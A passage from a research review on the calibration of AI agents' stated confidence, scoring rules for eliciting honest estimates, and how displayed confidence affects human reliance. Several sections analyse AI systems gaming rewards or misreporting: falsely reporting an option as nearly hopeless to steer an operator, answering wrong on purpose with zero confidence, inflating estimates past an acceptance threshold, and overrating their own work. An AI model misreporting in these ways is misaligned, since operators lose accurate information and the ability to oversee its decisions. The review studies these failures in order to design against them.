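A stated confidence can refer to any of these chances, so the wording of the prompt matters. *Position* (2026), a paper on self-consistency in language models, defines a forecast made before answering as the model's expected accuracy over repeated attempts at the same question. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. They found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so operators can't simply look up how far to trust a model's stated confidence.

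A probe reads the language model's internal activity, as the progress probe did for robots. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) cites work on probes that predict from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. Because a probe doesn't depend on the model's statements about itself, it may have an advantage if training has made the model sound confident.

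### Process reward models

A process reward model is usually a separate network that scores each step of a written solution. Developers mostly use it to pick the best of several solutions, which requires only that better ones score higher. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, tested whether the score also works as a probability. They define the success probability of a partial solution x₁, …, xₜ to a question q as

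p = Pr(the model eventually gives a correct answer | q, x₁, …, xₜ)

The probability that a model will reach a correct answer from a partial solution is V for a task that gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. A language model can restart from any point in its text, so the researchers had each model finish the same partial solution many times and counted the correct answers.

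The success probability depends on which model finishes the task, because a strong model may recover from a poor start that a weak one can't. A process reward model takes only the text as input, so it gives a start the same score whichever model will continue from it.

Park and colleagues mainly tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model from January 2025. It scored six small models' solutions to problems from MATH500, a standard test set, and from the harder AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025. The table shows the expected calibration error before and after their correction.

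| Model writing the solutions | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B (2025) | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |
| R1-Llama-8B (2025) | 0.131 | 0.091 | 0.476 | 0.076 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (2024) | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (2024) | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.401 | 0.087 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 0.237 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 0.078 |
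| Llama-3.2-1B (2024) | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |

For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME problems, the average gap was 51 points, and overestimates accounted for 97% of the squared error. The model solved 14% of these problems on its first attempt. Park and colleagues say the overestimation is worst for weak models and hard problems, but on AIME the two strongest reasoning models have the largest errors by this measure.

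The correction retrains the last part of the process reward model for each language model:

1. Have the language model write solutions to 500 training questions, and measure p after each step.
2. Replace the process reward model's output layer with one that produces several quantiles of p, such as the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles.
3. Train this layer with a loss that charges βd for an underestimate of size d and (1 − β)d for an overestimate of size d, where β is the quantile.

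For the 10% quantile, an overestimate is penalized nine times as heavily as an equal underestimate, so the output settles at a value below the success probability of about 90% of similar cases. A display could show it as a cautious lower estimate. The table uses the 50% quantile.

Methods that adjust only the score, including isotonic regression and histogram binning, generally worked poorly on AIME problems. The new layer also uses the process reward model's internal activity, which contains information about the question and the reasoning so far. It can therefore distinguish between two cases with the same score, which van der Laan and Kallus's recalibration can't do.

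Some of the improvement is unimpressive because Llama-3.2-1B solves only 0.4% of the AIME problems. A display that always showed zero would be almost as well calibrated as the corrected one.

Another experiment shows how little the raw scores varied. Park and colleagues used the estimates to decide how many solutions to sample for each question. To have a chance C of at least one correct solution, a model needs about

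log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

attempts. With C at 0.99, that is 7 attempts if p is 0.5 and 44 if p is 0.1. The raw scores led to an average of only 1.04 attempts per MATH500 question. One attempt is enough only if p is at least 0.99, so almost every question must have received a score that high before the model had written anything. An operator would have seen a full bar nearly every time. With the corrected estimates and a limit of 64 attempts, R1-Qwen-7B used 31% of the attempts and reached an accuracy of 85.7%, compared with 75.6% for a single attempt and 86.4% for all 64.

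*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) estimates the whole distribution of p instead of a few quantiles, so a developer can choose any level of caution without retraining. When quantiles are estimated separately, the 90% quantile can come out below the 50% one. The paper's method prevents this with conditional optimal transport, which learns to move raw scores onto the measured success rates with the least total squared movement, given the process reward model's internal activity. On a single scale, the mapping with the least movement keeps the values in order, so the quantiles can't cross.

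For R1-Qwen-7B on MATH500, this reduced the expected calibration error from 0.19 to 0.03, while the researchers' own version of quantile regression had an error of 0.09. The MATH500 data include questions used in training. On AIME, the error fell from 0.77 to 0.42, barely better than quantile regression's 0.43.

An average gap of 42 points is still far too large for a display. It also conflicts with Park and colleagues' result of 0.07 for the same model and competitions. Ma and colleagues implement quantile regression differently, but this can't explain why the uncorrected errors also differ (0.77 against 0.51). Developers should therefore test any such correction on their own agent before showing anyone the corrected estimates. Ma and colleagues add that their method can't fix a process reward model that ranks partial solutions badly.

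### Forecasts before, during and after a task

Mathematics problems are short compared with the work people now give to agents. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three models from late 2025 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that typically require changes to several files. One agent attempted each task, and a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. The second agent could read files but couldn't run the code. Each table cell gives the average forecast, then the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

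| When the agent made the forecast | GPT-5.2-Codex (35% succeeded) | Gemini 3 Pro (22% succeeded) | Claude Opus 4.5 (27% succeeded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70%, 0.62 | 99%, 0.53 | 64%, 0.64 |
| A quarter of the way through | 67%, 0.53 | 87%, 0.49 | 58%, 0.62 |
| Halfway through | 63%, 0.51 | 80%, 0.64 | 37%, 0.52 |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47%, 0.53 | 67%, 0.64 | 17%, 0.52 |
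| After the work | 73%, 0.58 | 77%, 0.51 | 61%, 0.55 |
| After the work, told to look for bugs | 61%, 0.55 | 62%, 0.57 | 47%, 0.64 |

Both before and after the work, each of the three models' average forecast was at least twice its actual success rate. The forecasts fell while the agents worked, which made most of them more accurate on average. But they fell about equally in successful and failed runs. Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts fell slightly more in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points). An operator who stepped in whenever the forecast dropped would have interrupted successful runs as often as failed ones.

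Seeing the finished patch then made the agents confident again. In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode option to a web browser. Before the work began, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success because it doubted that anyone could guess the exact name of an internal setting. After reading a plausible patch, the reviewing agent estimated an 82% chance, but the patch failed.

All three models' estimates separated successes from failures slightly better when made before the work than in the ordinary review afterwards. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, the difference could be due to chance. The 95% interval for GPT-5.2-Codex's 0.62, for example, runs from 0.50 to 0.75.

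Of the forecasts made before or after the work, those from a reviewer told to look for bugs were the best calibrated, but this instruction more than doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered forecasts by 11 points on successful patches and 12 on failed ones, which is no more useful as a warning than subtracting a constant from every forecast. Forecasts fell more on failed patches than on successful ones for Gemini 3 Pro (18 points against 5) and Claude Opus 4.5 (16 against 8). That would make the forecasts better at distinguishing failed patches from successful ones, but neither difference was statistically significant.

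Asking another company's model for a second opinion may not help much, for the same reasons that critics with similar training fail together. Before attempting the tasks, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of them, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Barkan and colleagues asked agents to forecast their success after every tool call, such as running a command or opening a file. They tested ten models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older set of software problems. All ten were overconfident. Only four models' forecasts separated successes from failures significantly better after finishing than after the first step: GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning, both from 2025, and the older GPT-4o and o1. Models that reason at length before acting did no better than the others.

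The Claude Sonnet models, up to Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), became more overconfident as they worked. Their discrimination rose at first, then dropped below its starting level. Their confidence increased quickly in runs that would succeed and slowly in runs that would fail, so the forecasts were most informative early on. For several of these models, discrimination improved again when the researchers asked them to reflect on their submitted answers.

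Seeing their past results helped the models only a little. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine coding contracts in a row, paying $1 for a success and charging $1 for a failure. They chose the contracts so that the model could complete about half of them, and told it the result of each one it accepted. Every model's average forecast of success stayed above 50%, however often it had failed. GPT-4.5 and the Claude Sonnet models earned considerably more as they went on, mainly because they accepted fewer contracts, and became only slightly better at telling which ones they could complete.

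### Results from newer models

More capable models are not reliably better at judging their own work. In *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), agents rebuilt programs from scratch and then rated their own results from 0 to 100, without access to the tests that determined the real score. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their results by an average of 20 points, and their ratings barely correlated with their real scores.

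Of the next models, GPT-5.6 Sol usually rated itself too highly. On several runs it gave itself scores in the mid-90s for work that passed fewer than half the tests. Claude Opus 5 usually rated itself too low, typically by more than 10 points. It gave itself 86 on two runs that scored 99.5 and 96.7. But on one very large program, both models estimated about 70 when their real scores were 7 and 14.5. Claude Opus 5's low ratings on good work therefore don't mean that it would warn an operator about bad work.

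*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) describes a much harder test. The researchers had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. They removed 13 that were already solved or badly stated, and the model solved nine of the remaining 87.

| Forecast | Conjectures | Solved |
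|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 38% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0% |

The average forecast was 62% and the success rate was 10%. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that forecasting 50% every time would score. But the area under the ROC curve was 0.71, so the forecasts were much better at ranking the conjectures than at predicting how many the model would solve. The model solved four of the 17 conjectures with forecasts of at least 75% and five of the other 70. A mathematician with time to check only a few attempts would do well to start with those 17.

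The way the list was made explains part of the overconfidence. The model chose conjectures because its forecasts for them were high, and any such selection would include many that it overrated. The ranking result is also uncertain because it rests on nine successes, five of which came from two groups of closely related problems.

### Hard tasks and failing attempts

An operator might use a forecast to decide whether to give the agent a task, which requires the forecast to distinguish tasks the agent can do from tasks it can't. The operator might also use it to decide whether to stop an attempt that is under way, which requires it to distinguish good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Most studies don't measure these two abilities separately.

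Hathidara measured an agent's recognition of hard tasks separately from its recognition of failing attempts, by running the agent several times on each of a set of household tasks in a text game. The agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest, but the method would work for any agent. Over the first three steps, the area under the ROC curve was 0.83 for telling tasks with high success rates from tasks with low ones, but only 0.61 for telling successful attempts from failed attempts at the same task. Further training on the outcomes of whole runs improved the agent's recognition of hard tasks at the first step, but didn't clearly improve its recognition of failing attempts in this game.

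A forecast that only identifies hard tasks has the same weakness as a display that only shows how sick a patient is. It may still be useful for language-model agents, since the operator can often do the task or give it to a different agent, but it is much less helpful once the work has started.

Failed runs also tend to last longer, so a score can seem to predict failure merely because it changes with time, as with the robots' progress probe. In Hathidara's recordings of three text environments, a formula based on the step number and the length of the output had areas under the curve of 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80. The stated confidence of agents trained to forecast their outcomes had areas of 0.68, 0.72 and 0.85. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence didn't consistently predict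 failure better than the step number did.

An agent's confidence in each step isn't enough to work out its chance of completing the whole run. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, each with a 95% chance of being right, and needs all ten. If the errors are independent, the run succeeds about 60% of the time. If the agent gets either every step right or every step wrong, depending on whether it understood the task, the run succeeds 95% of the time. Lin and colleagues found that errors in real runs are related, so the success rate also depends on how closely they are related. Scores for single steps can still help locate a mistake, and *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks* (2025) reports that such scores generally improved error detection in dialogue and tool use.

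Lin and colleagues propose using a different quantity to decide when to step in, the intervention advantage, which is based on whether acting now would change the outcome. If a short correction would raise a run's chance of success from 80% to 95%, the run may be worth stopping. A run with a 20% chance needs no interruption if nothing the operator could do would help. To measure the intervention advantage, researchers would have to copy an agent partway through a task, correct some of the copies, let the others continue, and compare how often each group succeeds, because recording whether each run succeeded isn't enough.

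## Whether an agent can be rewarded for honest estimates

Developers can make an agent's stated chances of success more accurate by including accuracy in its reward. This works well when the estimate doesn't affect what happens. But operators are shown estimates to influence their decisions, and if the reward doesn't account for that influence, a false estimate can earn the agent more reward than a true one.

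### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a reported probability and the eventual outcome into a reward or a penalty. It is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier score, used earlier to measure calibration, is strictly proper. Forecasters who believe an event has probability p and report q expect a penalty of

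p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Only the second term depends on the report, and that term is zero when q = p. Someone who thinks rain has an 80% chance expects a penalty of 0.16 for reporting 80% and 0.17 for reporting 90%.

The first term depends on how predictable the event is. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0 for a certainty. Weather forecasters can't affect the weather they predict, but an agent that influences a decision can affect which event it has to predict.

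### How a false estimate can pay

Suppose action A succeeds with probability 5% and action B with probability 80%. The operator takes whichever action the agent reports as more likely to succeed, and the developer penalises the agent by the Brier score of its estimate for that action.

| Report for A | Report for B | Action taken | Chance of success | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | B | 80% | 0.16 |
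| 5% | 1% | A | 5% | 0.0475 |

The agent gains by reporting B's chance of success as 1%, and nobody discovers the false report because the operator never tries B. The records would even show perfect calibration for the actions taken, because actions shown at 5% succeed 5% of the time.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with human experts. A company will invest in whichever of solar and wind energy has the better forecast, and it pays experts for improving the forecast of the option it chooses. The current forecasts give solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind 2/5. One expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert says so, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast was already right. If the expert also claims that wind has no chance, the company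 chooses solar, the worse investment, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

### Rules that reward good recommendations

Othman and Sandholm found a remedy in 2010 for a decision maker who always takes the action with the highest reported chance of success. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, derive it as a special case of a general theorem. If the agent reported a chance q for the chosen action, its reward is

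2q − q² if the action succeeds, and −q² if it fails

This reward equals 1 for success, or 0 for failure, minus the Brier score. If p is the true chance of success and q is the chance the agent reports, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)², so an honest agent expects p². That is 0.64 if the operator takes B and 0.0025 if the operator takes A, so the agent now does best by steering the operator to B and correctly reporting B's chance of success.

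*Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) shows that every proper rule for scoring a recommendation and its estimate amounts to giving or selling the agent shares in the outcome. Under the rule above, each share pays 1 if the action succeeds, and the agent in effect buys 2q shares for a total of q². The price of the next share starts at 0 and rises as the agent buys more, so the agent should stop when the price reaches its estimate of the chance of success. For action B, it buys 1.6 shares for 0.64 and expects them to pay 1.28. Owning shares gives the agent a reason to recommend the best action, and the number it buys reveals its estimate.

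Chen and Kash assume that the agent is risk neutral, cares only about its score and knows how the decision maker will choose. An agent with its own reasons to prefer one action could still gain by misreporting.

### What these rules cannot elicit

The rule gives the agent no reason to be honest about the actions it doesn't recommend. If it recommends B at 80%, it could report A as 5% or 79% and earn the same reward. This is a serious limitation for a display, because the gaps between the bars are part of what the display adds to the recommendation.

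Chen and colleagues prove that a reward can make honesty about every action strictly the best policy only if every action has some chance of being taken. The developer can then divide each penalty by the probability of the choice that led to it, so that rarely chosen actions count as much as common ones. Suppose action A has a 5% chance of success and action B has an 80% chance, and the operator takes the action with the higher reported chance 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time. An honest agent's expected total penalty is 0.0475 + 0.16, or about 0.21. If the agent instead reports B as 1%, its expected penalty is about 0.83, because a single success of B would carry a penalty of 0.99²/0.05, or about 19.6. But with an honest agent, the operator has to take A instead of B in one case out of 20, which no hospital would accept.

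Oesterheld and Conitzer also prove that, even for the recommended action, a proper rule can strictly reward honesty only about the expected value to the decision maker. If it rewarded accuracy about anything else, the agent would favour actions with predictable results. Suppose the best action leads to one of ten outcomes with equal probability, and another action always leads to the same bad outcome. Under a version of the Brier score where higher is better, honest forecasts earn 0.1 on average for the first action and 1 for the second. A developer could therefore reward a sepsis agent for honestly estimating the chance of survival, if survival is all the doctor cares about. Adding a reward for honestly estimating the chance of kidney damage could distort the agent's recommendation.

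Two papers offer ways around some of these limits. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) rewards forecasts of something that people can observe whichever action they take. This might be a panel's later rating of each treatment, though the agent would then be forecasting the panel's opinion. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) has several forecasters compete for a fixed total reward, while the decision maker uses the most favourable forecast for each action. If one forecaster reports 1% for B, another can report 80%. The operator then takes B, and the first forecaster loses to the second. This protection would fail if both forecasters made the same mistake about B.

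### Operators who reject low estimates

The Othman–Sandholm rule assumes that the operator takes the action with the highest estimate. A warning is meant to make the operator sometimes reject that action, which changes the agent's incentives.

Suppose the operator rejects any recommendation with an estimate below 50%, the agent gets no reward for a rejected recommendation, and the best action has a 30% chance of success. The agent gets nothing if it reports 30%, but if it reports 50%, the operator accepts and the agent's expected reward is 2 × 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.5² = 0.05. The agent gains by reporting 50% whenever the true chance is between 25% and 50%, which includes many of the cases where the operator most needs a warning.

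A developer who knows the threshold can remove the incentive to exaggerate by starting the share price at 50% instead of zero, which makes shares in an action with a 30% chance of success a bad purchase. The agent still has no reason to distinguish 30% from 10%, since the operator will reject both.

Rewards based on a threshold have been hard to use in practice. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) told a small language model a threshold t and gave it a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining, and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. With these rewards, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds t. In early experiments, t barely affected how often the model declined. Training went better when the model stated its confidence and the researchers averaged a rescaled version of the reward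 over all thresholds. When every threshold is equally likely, this average is the Othman–Sandholm rule.

### Training on human approval

Most chat models learn partly from human approval. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This process doesn't use a proper scoring rule, under which an honest estimate earns the best expected score.

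Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, compared two small models with versions trained on human preferences, asking each to rate its confidence from 0 to 10. The original models gave a wide range of ratings, while the preference-trained versions gave mostly high ones. The researchers then attached high or low confidence ratings to the same answers. The reward models consistently scored an answer higher when it came with a high rating, even if people had rejected that answer.

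The people who compare answers may dislike doubt more than they like certainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedged statements −1.86. Human raters also penalised hedges but showed no preference for expressions of certainty. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), reward models' accuracy at picking the correct answer fell by an average of 22.6% when that answer expressed uncertainty.

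Approval training can also distort a model's token probabilities, so they aren't a safe substitute for its stated confidence. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that the stated confidence of approval-trained models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, was often better calibrated than their token probabilities.

Leng and colleagues reduced the bias by retraining the reward model to give higher scores to high confidence on answers people had chosen and to low confidence on answers they had rejected. Compared with ordinary approval training, this lowered one model's calibration error on school mathematics by 6.4 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points. But this method teaches the model to be confident in answers people like, which are not always correct.

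### Adding calibration to the reward

When an answer key is available, developers can reward correctness directly, but that reward alone gives a model no reason to state low confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) therefore applied the Othman–Sandholm rule to answers. They gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and subtracted the Brier score of the stated confidence. They trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions about supplied texts, and another on mathematics. In this table, "unfamiliar" means other kinds of question.

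| Training questions | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Area under ROC curve | Calibration error, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness − Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Correctness | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | Correctness − Brier | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

The first row shows what a model would score if it stated 100% confidence every time. Adding the Brier score lowered accuracy by less than one point and made the stated confidence much more useful. The average gap on unfamiliar questions roughly halved, but at 21 to 25 points it is still too large for a display. On mathematics, a separate classifier trained to predict whether answers were correct had the same calibration error as the retrained model and a larger area under the curve (0.78), but it did worse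 on unfamiliar questions.

The correctness term is essential because a model chooses its answer, just as an agent chooses an action. A model rewarded only for calibration can give an answer that is certain to be wrong and state 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed that models learn to do this in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. When they trained a model with 3 billion parameters on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell below 0.1% on all four datasets.

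A correctness term that is too small leads the model to cheat on questions it would probably get wrong. If the developer subtracts twice the Brier score, an honest attempt with a chance p of being right earns p − 2p(1 − p) on average, which is negative when p is below one half. A deliberate error with 0% confidence earns zero. On a version of HotpotQA with some of the texts removed, training with this reward gave 53% accuracy on easy questions and 10% on hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% when only correctness was rewarded. The model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. When Tan and colleagues subtracted the Brier score only once, accuracy stayed close to that of correctness-only training.

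They also prove which rewards avoid this problem. Among other conditions, the expected reward for an honest report must rise with the chance of being right. Training with one reward that meets all the conditions still cut accuracy from 53% to 33% on easy questions in a harder mathematics set, so a good incentive doesn't guarantee successful training.

The size of the Brier term also matters because, with the full term, a right answer stated with 0% confidence earns no more than a wrong one, according to *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), a study of agents that use tools. Its remedies include reducing the term to a third. Training also reinforces only the confidence values a model already produces. According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a model that mostly uses a few values at the start tends to keep them despite the calibration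 reward. An operator would then see nearly the same number for many different cases. Adding an earlier training stage that teaches the model to use the whole scale reduces the problem.

### When a critic's output becomes a stated estimate

A critic learns to predict returns. Its training doesn't reward an estimate for changing what the operator does, so it has no incentive to report B as 1%. If nobody tries B, the critic may still be wrong about it, but only because it lacks data.

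Wu and colleagues compared models' stated confidence with a critic's value estimates on 100 very hard mathematics problems. The calibration error was 0.56 for the stated confidence of a model trained only on correctness, 0.18 for that of a model trained with the Brier term, and 0.06 for the critic's value at the end of the answer. The critic did worse than the Brier-trained model on factual questions, which neither had trained on (0.67 against 0.46).

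The critic loses its advantage if developers display its estimates and then train on what operators do in response. Suppose a treatment has a 60% chance of success, operators reject any treatment with an estimate below 50%, and the agent earns a reward of 1 only if the operator accepts the treatment and it succeeds. If the critic's first estimate is 65%, operators accept the treatment and the estimate settles at 60%. If the first estimate is 45%, operators always reject the treatment, so the reward is always zero and the estimate falls to 0%. Both final estimates predict the reward correctly, but the second would lead operators to reject a good treatment indefinitely.

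Training on corrections can have the same effect. In work by Liu, Liu and colleagues, a robot arm's critic learned lower values from human takeovers. If the person had been watching the critic's estimates, a low estimate could have prompted a takeover that then seemed to confirm it.

The same reward would directly encourage a language model that states its own estimate to exaggerate, since the model gets no reward unless it states at least 50%. Developers who don't train critics on acceptance will still tend to select one that overstates its values if they try several and keep the one whose recommendations operators accept most often.

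*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) considers experts who have a stake in the decision. Chen and colleagues describe the remedy as compensating the experts for their loss when the decision maker takes an action they like less. To do this for a trained agent, the developer would have to work out how much it is worth to the agent to have its recommendation accepted.

A simpler approach is to keep operators' decisions out of the estimate's training and judge each recommendation by an outcome that doesn't depend on whether the operator followed it, as *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) proposes for advice in general. A software company can do this by running its tests on a coding agent's patch even when the operator has rejected it. A hospital can't observe what a rejected treatment would have done, so its critic would have to learn from patients whose doctors had not seen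 the display.

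## How a displayed confidence changes what people do

Even an honest, accurate estimate is useful as a warning only if operators follow the agent less when the number is low, which is the argument's sixth premise. Researchers have mostly tested this with confidence scores, which are simpler than value estimates. Each answer is right or wrong, so researchers can count how often people follow bad advice.

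### Measures of reliance

Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, so either can change without the other. People may distrust a system and still have to use it. In their review of 22 experiments, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) use a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Trust calibration means adjusting trust to match how reliable the system is, ideally case by case. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output automatically. Under the EU's AI Act, providers must supply high-risk systems in a way that helps human overseers stay aware of this tendency (European Commission, *Article 14*).

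Most experiments ask people for their own answer, show them the AI's answer and let them change their mind. Suppose a person does this for 100 cases with two possible answers. The person and the AI agree at first in 70 cases. In the other 30, the AI is right 20 times and the person 10 times. The person then switches to the AI's answer in 14 of the 20 cases and 6 of the 10. The usual measures, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out as formulas, give these results:

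| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the AI's | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI after disagreement | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Accuracy with initial disagreement | Correct final answers after disagreement | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Relative AI reliance | Switches when only the AI was right | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Relative self-reliance | Own answers kept when only the person was right | 4 of 10 (40%) |

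The first two measures don't depend on who was right, so they can't show whether reliance was appropriate. The last two need to be read together, because someone who always switched would score 100% on one and 0% on the other. This person switched for 70% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice, so they could barely tell the two apart. They would have done better by always following the AI, which was right in 20 of the 30 disagreements. A useful warning would widen the gap between those two rates.

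Operators usually see a recommendation before they commit to an answer of their own, but 20 of the 22 experiments in the review collected people's own answers first, at least in part. Answering first may make people think harder about the case, so these experiments could understate automation bias. Almost all of them tested novices.

### Income predictions with and without a confidence score

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people recruited online to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each case came from the 1994 US census and listed eight facts, such as age, occupation and years of education. Participants also saw, next to each fact, the share of people with that characteristic who earned that much. They gained 5 cents for a correct final answer and lost 2 cents for a wrong one.

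After 20 practice cases, each person judged 40 cases, then chose between their own prediction and the AI's. The researchers varied three things:

- whether people saw the AI's confidence, in the form "correct 8 times out of 10"
- whether they saw its prediction or had to decide blindly whether to delegate
- whether the AI knew the person's marital status, which was the most informative fact

The confidence scores were well calibrated. The researchers picked equal numbers of cases from five confidence bands between 50% and 100%, so uncertain cases were more common than usual. People were right 65% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 75%.

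When people saw no confidence score, they switched to the AI about equally often whatever its confidence. Showing the score made them switch significantly more often when confidence was above 80%. It made little difference between 50% and 80%, although people seemed to follow the AI slightly less when its confidence was below 60%. The pattern was the same when people couldn't see the AI's prediction. The score therefore shifted people's reliance in the right direction, but mostly by making them follow high-confidence advice more. A warning needs to make operators follow low-confidence advice less, and the score had only a weak effect there.

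The accuracy of the final decisions didn't improve significantly, probably because the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people. However, the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Its three factors produced eight conditions with nine people in each. Chance alone could produce a difference in accuracy of about three points between the 36 people who saw the AI's confidence and the 36 who didn't, and about six points between two single conditions.

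The response to low confidence may be stronger in medicine. In a study of breast cancer diagnosis, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), low confidence significantly reduced people's trust in the AI and their agreement with it, and made them take longer to reach a diagnosis. High confidence increased trust only slightly. But *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which the confidence score hardly affected trust, while the AI's stated and observed accuracy affected it much more.

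### Weaker and stronger AI

Whether a confidence display helps may depend on how good the AI is compared with the person. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, had 135 people sort 192 blurred images into 16 categories. Each person worked with one of three image classifiers: one less accurate than people, one about as accurate and one more accurate. Some participants saw only the classifier's top choice. Others saw all 16 categories shaded green, with darker shades for higher confidence.

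| Classifier | Effect of display on the odds of a correct final answer | Effect on the odds of changing the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than people | −23% | +56% |
| About equal | No significant effect | +41% |
| Better than people | +14% | −30% |

These effects on accuracy are fairly small. If people would have been right 70% of the time without the display, they would be right about 64% of the time with the weakest classifier's display and 73% with the strongest one's.

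The display therefore made people change their answers more often when the advice was poor and less often when it was good, which is the opposite of what an operator needs. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that the weakest classifier's confidence misled people because it was the worst calibrated, but their experiment can't separate the effect of calibration from that of accuracy. The display also showed the classifier's second and third choices, which could have led people to change their answers regardless of the confidence shown.

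### Confident errors and hesitant right answers

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an AI shows high confidence in wrong advice or low confidence in right advice. The researchers gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers, of which people in a pilot study had solved about 26%. Participants answered each puzzle, saw a simulated AI's advice labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could then revise their answer. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on 10 of the 20 puzzles.

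A label counted as calibrated if the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. The advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points on the eight puzzles with calibrated labels, but by only 2 points on the seven where the AI was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence.

Fregosi and colleagues don't use "calibrated" in the usual sense. If an AI gives 80% confidence for each of 100 answers and 80 are right, its confidence is usually called calibrated, but they would count the 20 confident errors as miscalibrated. Their measure is closer to discrimination, which *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) calls metacognitive sensitivity. Developers therefore can't produce the 20-point gain by recalibrating a score that doesn't already separate good advice from bad.

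Fregosi and colleagues also measured automation bias, which here means giving up a right answer after wrong advice, and conservatism bias, which here means keeping a wrong answer despite right advice. The table gives the odds of each mistake relative to the odds of the correct response, so a value above 1 means the mistake was more common.

| AI's confidence | Automation bias | Conservatism bias |
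|---|---|---|
| High | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Medium | 0.07 | 1.44 |
| Low | 0.14 | 5.96 |

When advice was labeled low confidence, people avoided some wrong advice but also rejected most of the right advice they needed. Only 8 of the 15 high and low labels matched the correctness of the advice, barely better than chance, yet people still followed the labels and rated high-confidence advice as more useful.

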